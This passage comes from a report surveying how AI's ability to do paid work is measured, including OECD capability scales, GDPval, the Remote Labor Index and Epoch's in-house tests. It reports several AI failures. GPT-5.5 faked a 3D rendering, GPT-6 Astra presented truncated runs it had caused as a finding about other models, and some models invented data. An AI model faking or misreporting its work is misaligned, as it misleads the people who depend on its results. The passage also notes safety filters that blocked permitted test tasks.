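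Prunty and colleagues accept this and describe the suitability scores as comparative. They would like to rate real workplace tasks with the same guides they used for the test questions. That would bring the level of ability a job requires back into the comparison, but it needs a large set of examples of real work, which doesn't exist for most jobs.

The study also did not collect any profiles of people. The researchers propose giving suitable parts of the test to human workers, so that people and AI systems would appear on the same scales. Until somebody does this, the AI profiles have no human baseline. We can say that Gemini 3.1 Pro planned better than the other five systems on these questions, but not whether it planned better than a typical office manager.

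All the questions were in text, and most were short. This matters less for someone who answers emails than for a machine operator, whose work depends on seeing and handling things. Text questions are also a poor measure of how well a system would handle a long project in which each decision affects the next. The researchers say their test covers such work thinly, so the true differences between systems may be larger than the profiles show.

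Even perfect workplace ratings would describe what a task demands of a person, and a machine may do the task differently. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and procedural memory but AI systems may often succeed by matching patterns from their training. Tools can also remove a demand. The study tested models on their own, but software that tracks where everything is would largely make up for poor object permanence. A company that relied on the profile might then reject a system for a stockroom job it could do well with such software.

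## Expert ratings of what occupations require

The employees in Prunty and colleagues' survey said which capabilities mattered in their jobs, but not how much of each their jobs required. O\*NET has ratings of both. Trained analysts read a description of each occupation and rate 52 abilities for importance and level. The level scale runs from 0 to 7 and comes with examples. For understanding speech, following a television commercial is a 2 and following a lecture on advanced physics is a 6.

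To compare jobs with AI, researchers need a second set of ratings that describes what AI can do on a matching list of abilities. They can then assess each occupation without having an AI system do any of the work. This method is cheap enough to cover nearly every job, including dishwashers and roofers' helpers, which tests of computer work leave out. Economists call the result an occupation's "exposure" to AI, a deliberately vague word that covers both work AI might take over and work it might help with.

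### Abilities as a link between jobs and benchmarks

*Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) presents an early model of this kind. It starts with two lists that have little in common: 59 generic work tasks, such as lifting people, reading emails and advising customers, taken from two surveys of workers and O\*NET, and 328 benchmarks and competitions that AI researchers use. Hardly any job involves playing poker or Go, but a program needs memory, learning and planning to play them well, and many jobs require the same abilities.

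The researchers therefore linked the two lists through 14 cognitive abilities, which match those that co-author José Hernández-Orallo drew up with Karina Vold. One table links each task to the abilities it needs, and another links each ability to the benchmarks that test it. A reader can follow the links from AI research to jobs, or start with a job that has little exposure to AI and see which benchmarks would need more research before AI affected it.

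In a much simplified example with invented numbers, 30% of AI research activity concerns vision, 20% language and 2% understanding other minds. A task that needs vision and language scores 50, and one that needs language and understanding other minds scores 22. An occupation's score combines the scores of its tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter most in the job.

These scores measure how much research is going on, not how well AI performs. For an earlier measure, Felten, Raj and Seamans fitted a straight line to progress on each benchmark. Tolan and colleagues objected that progress comes in jumps, which makes the lines hard to compare, and thought research activity was more comparable across fields. That may be true, but activity is a poor guide to ability because researchers tend to work on problems they haven't solved and move on once they have. A high count might mean that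 AI is about to master something or that it has been stuck for years. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that some effort may be going into dead ends.

A 2021 study found that AI research focused heavily on vision, hearing and the control of movement, abilities linked to tasks that take up comparatively little labour in rich countries. Language models have since changed what researchers work on, which is a reason not to rely on the study's rankings.

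Exposure scores are also difficult to check against employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* extended Felten and colleagues' measure to 23 countries and found no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure and its employment growth. Among occupations that use computers heavily, however, the more exposed ones grew faster. These results don't show that the ability ratings were wrong, since a tool that makes workers more productive can increase demand for them.

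### Twelve experts and thirteen tasks

Researchers could ask experts directly whether AI can do the work, rather than assess the abilities it requires. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried this in two pilot studies in 2022. Its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes how 12 computer scientists judged 13 tasks from German and American exams that certify workers in six occupations: dental medical assistant, nurse, cosmetologist, office management assistant, technical product designer and metalworker.

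In the first pilot, the experts rated their confidence that AI could carry out each task, from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"). They could assume the use of any technique that had worked in research and a reasonable amount of preparation for the new task. They also said which steps of the task AI could do on its own.

The experts' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%. It was high for the dental assistant's tasks, which relied on looking up knowledge, and low for tasks that needed manual skill. The experts gave AI a 35% chance of being able to do a manicure and a 19% chance for a chemical wave, which involves placing rods in a client's hair.

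At least seven of the 12 experts agreed on nine of the 13 tasks, saying that AI could do four and couldn't do five. The OECD calls this "full consensus", even though as few as seven experts may have agreed on a task. Across all the tasks, Hernández-Orallo's average confidence was 30% and Guillaume Avrin's was 73%, while the other ten experts were between 40% and 60%. The four robotics specialists were more optimistic than the rest, but four people are too few to show that their specialism was the reason. A different panel could easily have produced different ratings.

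The experts had trouble partly because they knew AI much better than they knew the jobs. One design task asked for a 3D computer model without saying what the object was, so it could have been a cup or a car. Some experts went online to find out what cosmetologists and nurses do. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. The tasks with short descriptions may have been easier, but a short description can also leave out what makes the work hard. The same problem could affect occupation ratings based on O\*NET, where a typical task is a single sentence.

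For the second pilot, the OECD added videos and a fuller analysis of each task. It also had the experts rate AI on each capability a task required, instead of on the task as a whole. The capability definitions came from the consulting firm McKinsey, with three levels of performance for each. The experts liked the idea but found the categories unclear and couldn't tell what "human level" meant on the scales. Some of these problems were specific to McKinsey's scales, so the OECD began developing its own.

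### Nine scales with five levels

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. AI researchers and psychologists rate AI on general scales, and people who know the jobs can then say what level each job requires, so nobody has to be an expert on both AI and the job.

Three of the OECD's nine scales cover seeing, handling objects and the general intelligence of robots. The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. On every scale, level 1 is for problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 is for a system that can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The technical volume also contains a draft scale for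 consciousness, which the OECD left out of the published set.

The experts used test results where they could, but relied more on their own judgement for social interaction and creativity, which had few suitable tests. The scales describe each level in ordinary language. At level 2 on the social scale, a system can recognise individuals, detect emotions from tone and context, and apply past experience to recurring problems, but it has trouble with groups and subtler emotional states. At level 4, it can attract a waiter's attention, tell when a student has lost interest, and judge when to interrupt a group. It also understands the motives of the people it deals with and keeps a clear role among them.

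The experts rated the best AI systems of November 2024 at level 3 on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at level 2 on the other five. *From PISA to AI*, an OECD blog post by the team behind the indicators, concluded that AI was still well behind humans on every scale.

The OECD says that AI's placement at levels 2 and 3 is an indirect consequence of how the experts built the scales, with AI's achievements so far at the bottom and the remaining challenges at the top. AI was therefore almost certain to land near the middle, so the descriptions of what it could and couldn't do are more informative than the level numbers.

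No single system had all nine ratings. AI's level 2 rating for problem solving was based on specialised programs that plan deliveries or check designs for errors. Language models could accept problems in everyday language, a level 3 skill, but the OECD put them closer to level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle. The level 3 rating for creativity was based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program, while typical language models were at level 2. An employer who wanted all nine capabilities at the rated levels would have needed to connect several systems, which is close to the collection of separate programs that Nilsson didn't want.

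GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got level 2 on the social scale. GPT-4o was much better at solving social problems and had a strong social memory, but the scale also gives credit for having a body and a distinct identity, which GPT-4o lacked, so a chatbot can't reach the top however well it understands people. This helps explain why experts can rate AI's social ability low while text benchmarks rate it high. Level 2 is reasonable for a waiter's job but probably too low for an online counsellor's. The OECD also wrote that AI "lacks theory of mind", which was already hard to reconcile with GPT-4's results on most of the written tests in 2024.

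### The gap for a teacher

To show how the scales apply to work, the OECD used a task that O\*NET lists for teachers, adapting methods and materials to students' varying needs and interests. It judged that the task requires level 5 for language, level 5 for social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. The simplest measure of how far AI falls short is the required level minus AI's level, or zero if AI already meets the requirement.

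| Scale | Level the task requires | AI's level, November 2024 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

On these figures, AI of late 2024 was furthest from a teacher in social interaction, which seems plausible. However, the OECD describes its judgements about teachers as tentative, and the two level 5 ratings look too high, because no teacher can do what level 5 describes. A system at level 5 for language can learn any language "on the fly" from a small amount of data. A system at level 5 for social interaction has an unlimited social memory and adapts instantly to the most complex situations. The OECD describes a teacher as someone who builds rapport, handles ambiguity and responds to emotional cues. That is closer to level 4, where one of the examples is detecting that a student has lost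 interest.

If the task requires level 4 on all three scales, the total gap falls from 7 to 5. If we keep the OECD's original requirements but compare the teacher with a language model alone instead of the best system on each scale, AI's level for problem solving drops to 1 and the total gap rises to 8. So the gap for one task can range from 5 to 8 even if people agree on what teachers and AI systems can do.

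The subtraction also treats all levels as equal steps, which they aren't. For example, the scales differ on how hard it is to stop language models from making things up. Critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 for metacognition, but on the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, the problem of invented answers isn't solved until level 5. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. A gap of 2 for language might therefore be much easier to close than a gap of 2 for problem solving, or much harder.

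### From one task to 900 occupations

The OECD planned to have people who know the jobs rate a representative sample of occupations and tasks. It would then use AI and statistical methods to estimate the required levels for the rest of O\*NET's roughly 900 occupations and their many thousands of tasks. Nobody would rate most of the occupations directly, so mistakes like those in the teacher example could spread to similar jobs.

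In May 2026, *The OECD AI exposure measure* compared the nine indicators with the requirements of occupations and combined the results into an "AI Capability Gap index". A low value means AI is close to what the occupation requires, which the paper treats as high potential exposure. AI came closest to the requirements of occupations that involve routine information processing, administrative work and tasks that follow explicit rules. It was furthest from the requirements of those that depend on judgement in context, understanding people, complex decisions and responsibility.

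Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The small gap for food preparation is surprising because the experts had put AI at level 2 for handling objects, where the typical system is a robotic arm in a tightly controlled factory.

A total gap can be small because a job requires little on most of the scales. Suppose AI meets a kitchen job's requirements on eight scales but falls two levels short on handling objects, for a total gap of 2. For an office job where AI falls one level short on each of four scales, the total is 4. The kitchen job looks more exposed, even though a system that crushes tomatoes when it picks them up can't make a salad. The nine separate gaps are more useful than the total, and the OECD's paper reports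 that some occupations are mainly exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robotics and machine vision.

Even a gap of zero on every scale wouldn't show that a system can do the job. The experts gave language models level 3 for language because the models had most of the abilities described at that level, despite their tendency to invent information. A bookkeeping job that required level 3 would show no gap for language, even though inventing invoice numbers would be unacceptable in that job. The OECD accepts that the indicators are too broad to evaluate particular applications of AI and recommends using them to identify larger changes across jobs.

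A single rating for each occupation also hides differences between people with the same job title. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises most existing indices for treating an occupation as a uniform set of tasks. Such indices give a secretary in a two-person law firm the same score as one in a large hospital. Partly for such reasons, exposure scores are only a rough guide to where people use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that they explained some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between occupations.

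Exposure is an even weaker guide to which jobs will disappear. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, first assesses whether AI can do a meaningful share of an occupation's tasks but doesn't treat the result as a forecast. Lower prices, for instance, may bring in enough new customers that an industry needs more workers.

Ratings are most useful for questions about the whole economy that would be too expensive to answer by testing. An analyst can raise AI's level on the language scale by one and recalculate the gap for every occupation in minutes. The results could help a government decide which training courses to review first, or a tester choose which jobs justify the expense of a trial.

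### How quickly the ratings age

Ratings of AI can become outdated before publication. In the 2022 pilots, the experts considered documenting work steps moderately challenging and communicating with patients one of the hardest tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the second pilot, and the OECD later noted that ChatGPT seemed to have closed some of the gaps in the middle of the range.

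The indicators were also behind the latest models when they were published. The experts finalised their ratings in November 2024, and the OECD published them seven months later, after OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 had become available. The OECD left these reasoning models for the next edition and promised an update in early 2026. In June 2026, the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured the new exposure measure but no revised ratings. The "current" AI in that measure is therefore presumably the AI of late 2024.

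Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports that if AI's cognitive capabilities advanced by one level, exposure would extend well beyond clerical work to computing, business and finance, and parts of management. The OECD's experts had rated language models lower on problem solving because the models were brittle, but in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. One result on games doesn't establish a new level on the OECD's scale, but the scenario with AI one level higher may now describe the present better than the main result does.

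The OECD also planned to launch a monthly survey of AI experts in 2026, modelled on a panel of economists at the University of Chicago. This would make the ratings much more current, though the experts might still disagree as widely as they did in the pilots. The OECD intends to start developing new tests in 2027 for levels that have no adequate ones.

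## Samples of paid work graded against professionals

Evaluators who doubt experts' ratings of AI can instead give AI systems real work and have professionals grade the results. Since 2025, research groups have done this with spreadsheets, floor plans, videos and many other products that people are paid to make. The best scores in late 2026 ranged from about 19% on one test to 65% on another, largely because the tests use different tasks and count success differently.

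### GDPval

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and within each sector they picked occupations that had the highest total earnings and were mostly digital. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks.

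Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation, based on work they had done. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a page from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reproduces one task in which an audio and video technician draws a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The prompt lists the five musicians and their equipment, and specifies that the drummer wants a speaker at about the 10 o'clock position. The plan must show every microphone, amplifier and speaker, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

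Patwardhan and colleagues had people grade work on 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons.

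The graders could sometimes have guessed which work came from AI, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably unavoidable, because professionals have different tastes in slides and reports.

Models lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently omitted promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. A few faults were easy to fix. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers told it to turn its files into images and inspect them, which removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

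### A win-or-tie rate of 50%

If two equally good professionals did all 220 tasks and graders never called a tie, each would win about half the comparisons, so a model that scored 50% would be producing work about as good as a professional's. With ties, parity requires a slightly higher score. If graders called 10% of the comparisons ties, each professional would win 45% and tie 10%, for a win-or-tie rate of 55%. Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly below parity in 2025.

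This parity covers only the finished product, which is one part of the job. The band's technician has to find out what each musician wants before drawing anything, then set up the stage at every venue and cope when a microphone fails halfway through a song. GDPval tests only the drawing, and the prompt supplies everything the technician had to learn from the musicians. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real workers often have to figure out what the task is, and they found that models did worse with less context. They also left out tasks that require talking to other people, using a company's own software or relying on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

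A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. A professional's losing stage plan is probably still one the band could use, while a model that loses may have supplied no plan at all. A professional and a model with the same win rate could therefore be worth very different amounts to an employer.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who asks a model for the work, checks the result, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the job unaided if the model keeps failing. In the scenarios they analysed, this could save time and money. The savings depend on the expert spotting the faults, and an invented figure in a spreadsheet is harder to spot than black squares.

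### Ratings without people

Artificial Analysis still uses the GDPval tasks but no longer reports how often models match professionals. It gives each model a web browser and a command line, compares the models' work in blind pairs, and converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

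The firm fixes the score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking in late 2026 with 1866, which implies it would win about 82% of its comparisons with the DeepSeek model. Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points of Claude. The margin of error is about 26 points, so the three were effectively tied.

These ratings don't show how the models compare with people. A professional could rate 1500 or 2200 without changing any model's rating. If all the models improved by the same amount, their ratings would stay the same. To connect the scale to human work, Artificial Analysis would have to include professionals' work in the comparisons, as OpenAI did in 2025.

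### Whole freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, along with the client's brief and any files that came with it, and added a few dozen projects from elsewhere. They left out physical work, teamwork, projects that involve dealing with the client (such as tutoring), and work whose results take a long time to appear. The final 240 projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and include architecture, animation, game development, audio editing and data analysis. The professionals had taken a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

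Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and judge, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading each project against a detailed checklist, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The best of the first six agents, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed successfully were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. In about 400 evaluations, 46% of AI submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupted or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent. Some submissions had more than one of these problems. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one view to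 the next. Agents did better at separating vocals from music, making logos, writing reports and programming simple interactive charts.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, but they rejected nearly everything, so their agreement would have been high even if they had accepted different pieces of work. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex.

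Scores rose quickly over the following year.

| Date | System | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. However, Clark (2026) gives Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1% in *Import AI 464*. Anthropic published the November figures in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

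Part of the rise came from better software around the models. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the July systems had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work. A second AI agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. Nobody has reported how Manus would have done under those conditions, so the table can't show how much of the improvement since 2025 came from the models. But the three July models had much the same help, and Fable 5 still did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8.

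The jump to 41.3% is too large to be due to chance. With about 240 projects, chance would typically move a score of that size by no more than about 6 points in either direction. Fable 5.2 can evidently finish many freelance projects to a professional standard, though it still fails on most of them.

Grading gets harder as the work improves. The Decoder describes a rendering that GPT-5.5 had faked. An evaluator could detect the fakery only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Evaluators in the 2025 tests spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, which is long enough to reject an eight-second video but may be too short to find a well-hidden fault in a building.

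### Grading by computer

People are slow and expensive graders, so Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, wrote programs to do most of the grading. Their test covers 55 fields. To choose them, they grouped the occupations in O\*NET and the related US government classification by the software people use, and left out sectors whose main work isn't digital. More than 250 experts contributed, mostly by submitting projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. Sun and colleagues published only about a tenth of the 1,490 tasks, to limit contamination.

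A typical grading program first checks a basic requirement and then measures quality. If the task is to program a cutting machine, for example, the grader checks whether the tool would collide with anything. If it would, the work scores zero, however good the rest is. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches the expert's. For a few products such as video clips, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the result.

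Grading by program is cheap and consistent, but it limits what the test can include. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because a program can't check whether the game is good. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the two. But a game designer's most valuable work is designing new games. A program might also fail an unusual solution that an expert would accept, although a committee of experts reviews each task partly to prevent this.

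The June 2026 paper reports results on the public tasks, which Sun and colleagues divided into three groups. The best system, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, got full marks on 24.0% of all the tasks, 38.1% of the easiest group, and none of the hardest. The group most relevant to breadth across fields has 55 tasks, one for each field, and no system passed more than 23.6% of them. One task is too little to show whether a system can work in a field, so this figure is better evidence about performance across all the fields than about performance in any one of them.

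The main results include no score for people. Sun and colleagues stopped each system after five hours, and the experts who supplied the projects might also have failed many of them in that time. Another expert working at a normal pace might have produced different work that the grading program would have marked wrong.

Sun and colleagues found that about three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Agents often wrote a quick script when an expert would have opened a specialised program. Graphical software was the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but most agents rarely used it. This weakness may be shrinking. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long per task.

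The harness also affected the scores. Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 20.4% in Cursor, a coding tool from another company. But Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice among well-built harnesses.

### From 24% to 59.3%

By September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the best reported score on Agents' Last Exam had reached 59.3%. That is more than double the share of professional projects completed in the June results, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.7% in the results reported with the 59.3%, whereas Sun and colleagues had given the same model 22.0% in June.

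Fable 5 is unlikely to have improved that much after its release, so something about the test or the scoring must have changed. The 48.7% may include partial credit, while the 22.0% counts only tasks on which the model got full marks. Sun and colleagues also published average scores that include partial credit, and combining these across the three groups gives Fable 5 about 40%. A better harness or a different set of tasks could explain the remaining gap.

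A safer comparison is between systems within the September results, where the leader was about 11 points ahead of Fable 5. That is still a large improvement, but much smaller than the 35-point gap between the two headline figures.

### A research organisation tests its own jobs

The research organisation Epoch AI gave AI models work that its own staff do. The project began when one researcher, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his tasks to AI agents, which failed all of them. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, he argued that employers and workers should run such tests regularly.

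Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the larger test that followed in October 2026 in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

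Staff had written criteria for each task, based on what they would expect from a colleague. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a human had submitted it, and the criteria that the models met may have been the easier ones, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the work.

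The most revealing failure came in a small trial experiment, where GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the other models' output length too low and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities. A junior researcher could also set the limit too low, but a good one would be suspicious of the result. In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. The models did better at programming and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

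Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, which is good evidence that the model is useful in practice. But removing tasks makes the average score a poor measure of progress. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI can do, the score could stay near 65% while AI takes over more and more of the work. The number of tasks removed would be worth reporting alongside the score.

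In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two newest leading models, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch's tests are among the most realistic because the people who set the standard would use the work. But they cover only 11 tasks at one small research organisation, so they provide little evidence about whether models can do the work of accountants or paralegals.

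### Choosing tasks by value or by breadth

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, thinks most broad tests choose the wrong tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, or from the O\*NET list, as Agents' Last Exam does. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and will become more so. In their view, many tasks already don't justify the price of the best models, so anyone tracking those models should test them where they will matter most.

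GDPx has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law and AI research. Its designers deliberately left out government and real estate. Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch on 1 November 2026, with 12%. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. Safety filters stopped both newer models from attempting certain tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment, so some of their failures don't show a lack of ability. An employer in one of those fields would care about the blocked tasks, but a tester measuring ability should report them separately.

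Kan and colleagues make a good case for comparing the best models on hard tests in valuable fields, since a test on which every leading model scores 90% can't separate them. Their argument doesn't work for measuring breadth, because finding out what share of occupations a system can handle requires sampling across occupations, including those where AI seems unpromising. A score of 100% on GDPx wouldn't show whether a system can do anything useful in a town hall or an estate agency.

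Patwardhan and colleagues also start from a list of occupations because it covers areas where few people use AI yet. Data on current use would miss those areas, as would a list of fields that experts expect AI to transform. Sun and colleagues add that developers tend to improve AI quickly in fields that have good tests. They matched 16 earlier tests to their 55 fields and found that 13 fields had no coverage. Two of the best models scored lowest in education, below 25%, which neither GDPx nor a programming test would have revealed.

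The broad tests are still far from representative samples of work. GDPval's method favours occupations with large total wages, so it misses the many small ones. Its five graded tasks per occupation also can't represent everything a lawyer or an engineer does. The Remote Labor Index reflects what clients buy from freelancers, which includes a lot of design and very little management.

### Physical work

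Two tests from November 2026 give some idea of how well AI can control humanoid robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind described a trial in which a real humanoid robot, running models designed for robots, picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. It succeeded 96% of the time.

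The difference between 61% and 96% is little evidence of which AI is better, because Astra had ten different tasks while the factory robot repeated one kind of work. Astra's result is arguably more interesting for breadth, because the model can also write a report or analyse data, and nobody built it mainly to control a body. That makes it closer to the single general-purpose system that Nilsson wanted.

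The factory trial is stronger evidence about actual work. A simulation can leave out greasy parts, worn grippers and people walking past. A production line has all of these, though it is much more orderly than a private kitchen or a roof. At a 96% success rate, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail with about 20 of them. That might be fine if the robot detected each failure and tried again, but not if each failure stopped the line.

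Success rates like these don't compare a robot with a worker. To make that comparison, as GDPval did for documents, testers would need to record how fast experienced packers work on the same line and how often they drop or misplace a part. They would also need to test many more kinds of work, since packing car parts is only a small part of what factory workers do, and cleaning, cooking, nursing and building also employ large numbers of people.

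### Why the scores differ so much

The same model can do very well on one test of digital work and poorly on another. Opus 5.5 led the GDPval-AA ranking but completed about 21% of the freelance projects and scored 12% on GDPx. GPT-6 Astra met 65% of Epoch's criteria but completed about 21% of the freelance projects. Most of the difference between a model's scores must therefore come from the tests and the harnesses.

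| Test | What the system receives | What the percentage counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A full description and reference files | Comparisons won or tied against a professional | 47.6% (2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Projects at least as good as a professional's and acceptable to a client | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | A description, files and software | Tasks with full marks | 24.0% (June 2026) |
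| Epoch's staff work | About what a new employee would get | Criteria met, averaged over tasks | 65% (October 2026) |

Task length explains some of the gap. GDPval's tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and the freelance projects take about four times as long, which gives a system more chances to make a mistake that spoils the final product. The two tests also involve different kinds of work. Many of the freelance projects produce video, sound or 3D models, and Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that couldn't check such work and correct it. The same agents might have found a 30-hour writing project easier than a five-hour animation.

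GDPval also gives models the right files and a precise description of the task, but gathering those files and defining the task can be a large part of a real job. In AA-Briefcase, a separate test from Artificial Analysis, models have to sort through thousands of messy files and balance the demands of different people. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria of any model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks.

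Grading rules can have an even larger effect. Suppose a model prepares 100 budgets, and every one contains an error that a client wouldn't accept. If the professional's budgets are just as flawed, the model could win half its comparisons with the professional and still fail a fixed standard every time. If all 100 of the model's budgets are acceptable but the professional's are slightly better, the model meets the fixed standard every time but loses every comparison.

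Partial credit makes a similar difference. The two leading models in Epoch's test met 65% of the criteria, but they would have scored zero if Epoch had counted only the results that its staff would accept without changes. The first figure is more useful to someone who plans to finish the work by hand, and the second to someone who wants to use it without checking it.

All these scores would be much easier to interpret if a second professional did the same tasks. On GDPval, an equally good professional should score slightly above 50%. On the Remote Labor Index, the original freelancer's work sets the standard, but another competent freelancer would probably fall short of it on some projects. Fable 5.2's 41.3% would be about half the human rate if other freelancers typically passed 80% of the time, but close to the human rate if they passed only 50%.

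## AI systems in use, and whether test scores predict performance at work

Records of AI use show which tasks people choose to give to AI, whereas the tasks in tests of paid work are chosen by researchers. The records cover hundreds of occupations, far more than any of the tests. But people may use AI for a task without getting a good result, and a good result may not replace anyone's work.

### Matching conversations to occupations

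For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples about a million conversations from one week and has Claude match each one to an O\*NET task, such as modifying software to correct errors. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in an earlier count. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the latest figure, from February 2026, was also about 49%. In the earlier count, people had used Claude for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only about 4% of occupations.

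Even the 49% comes from a lenient count. A task can qualify if it appears in as few as 15 out of a million conversations, and it stays on the list once it has appeared in one sample. The user also doesn't have to hold the job. A tenant who asks about a lease may add to the count for property managers, and 42% of the February conversations were personal. However, the count leaves out all use of other companies' models.

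*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, matched 200,000 American conversations with the chatbot Bing Copilot to 332 work activities, which are broader than O\*NET's tasks and apply across occupations. For each conversation, GPT-4o first summarised what the user wanted and, separately, what the chatbot did. A program ranked the activities by similarity to each summary, and GPT-4o then selected the ones that fitted. If a cook asks why a sauce has split, for example, the cook's goal is to prepare food, but the chatbot gives advice. In 40% of conversations, the two sets had no activities in common.

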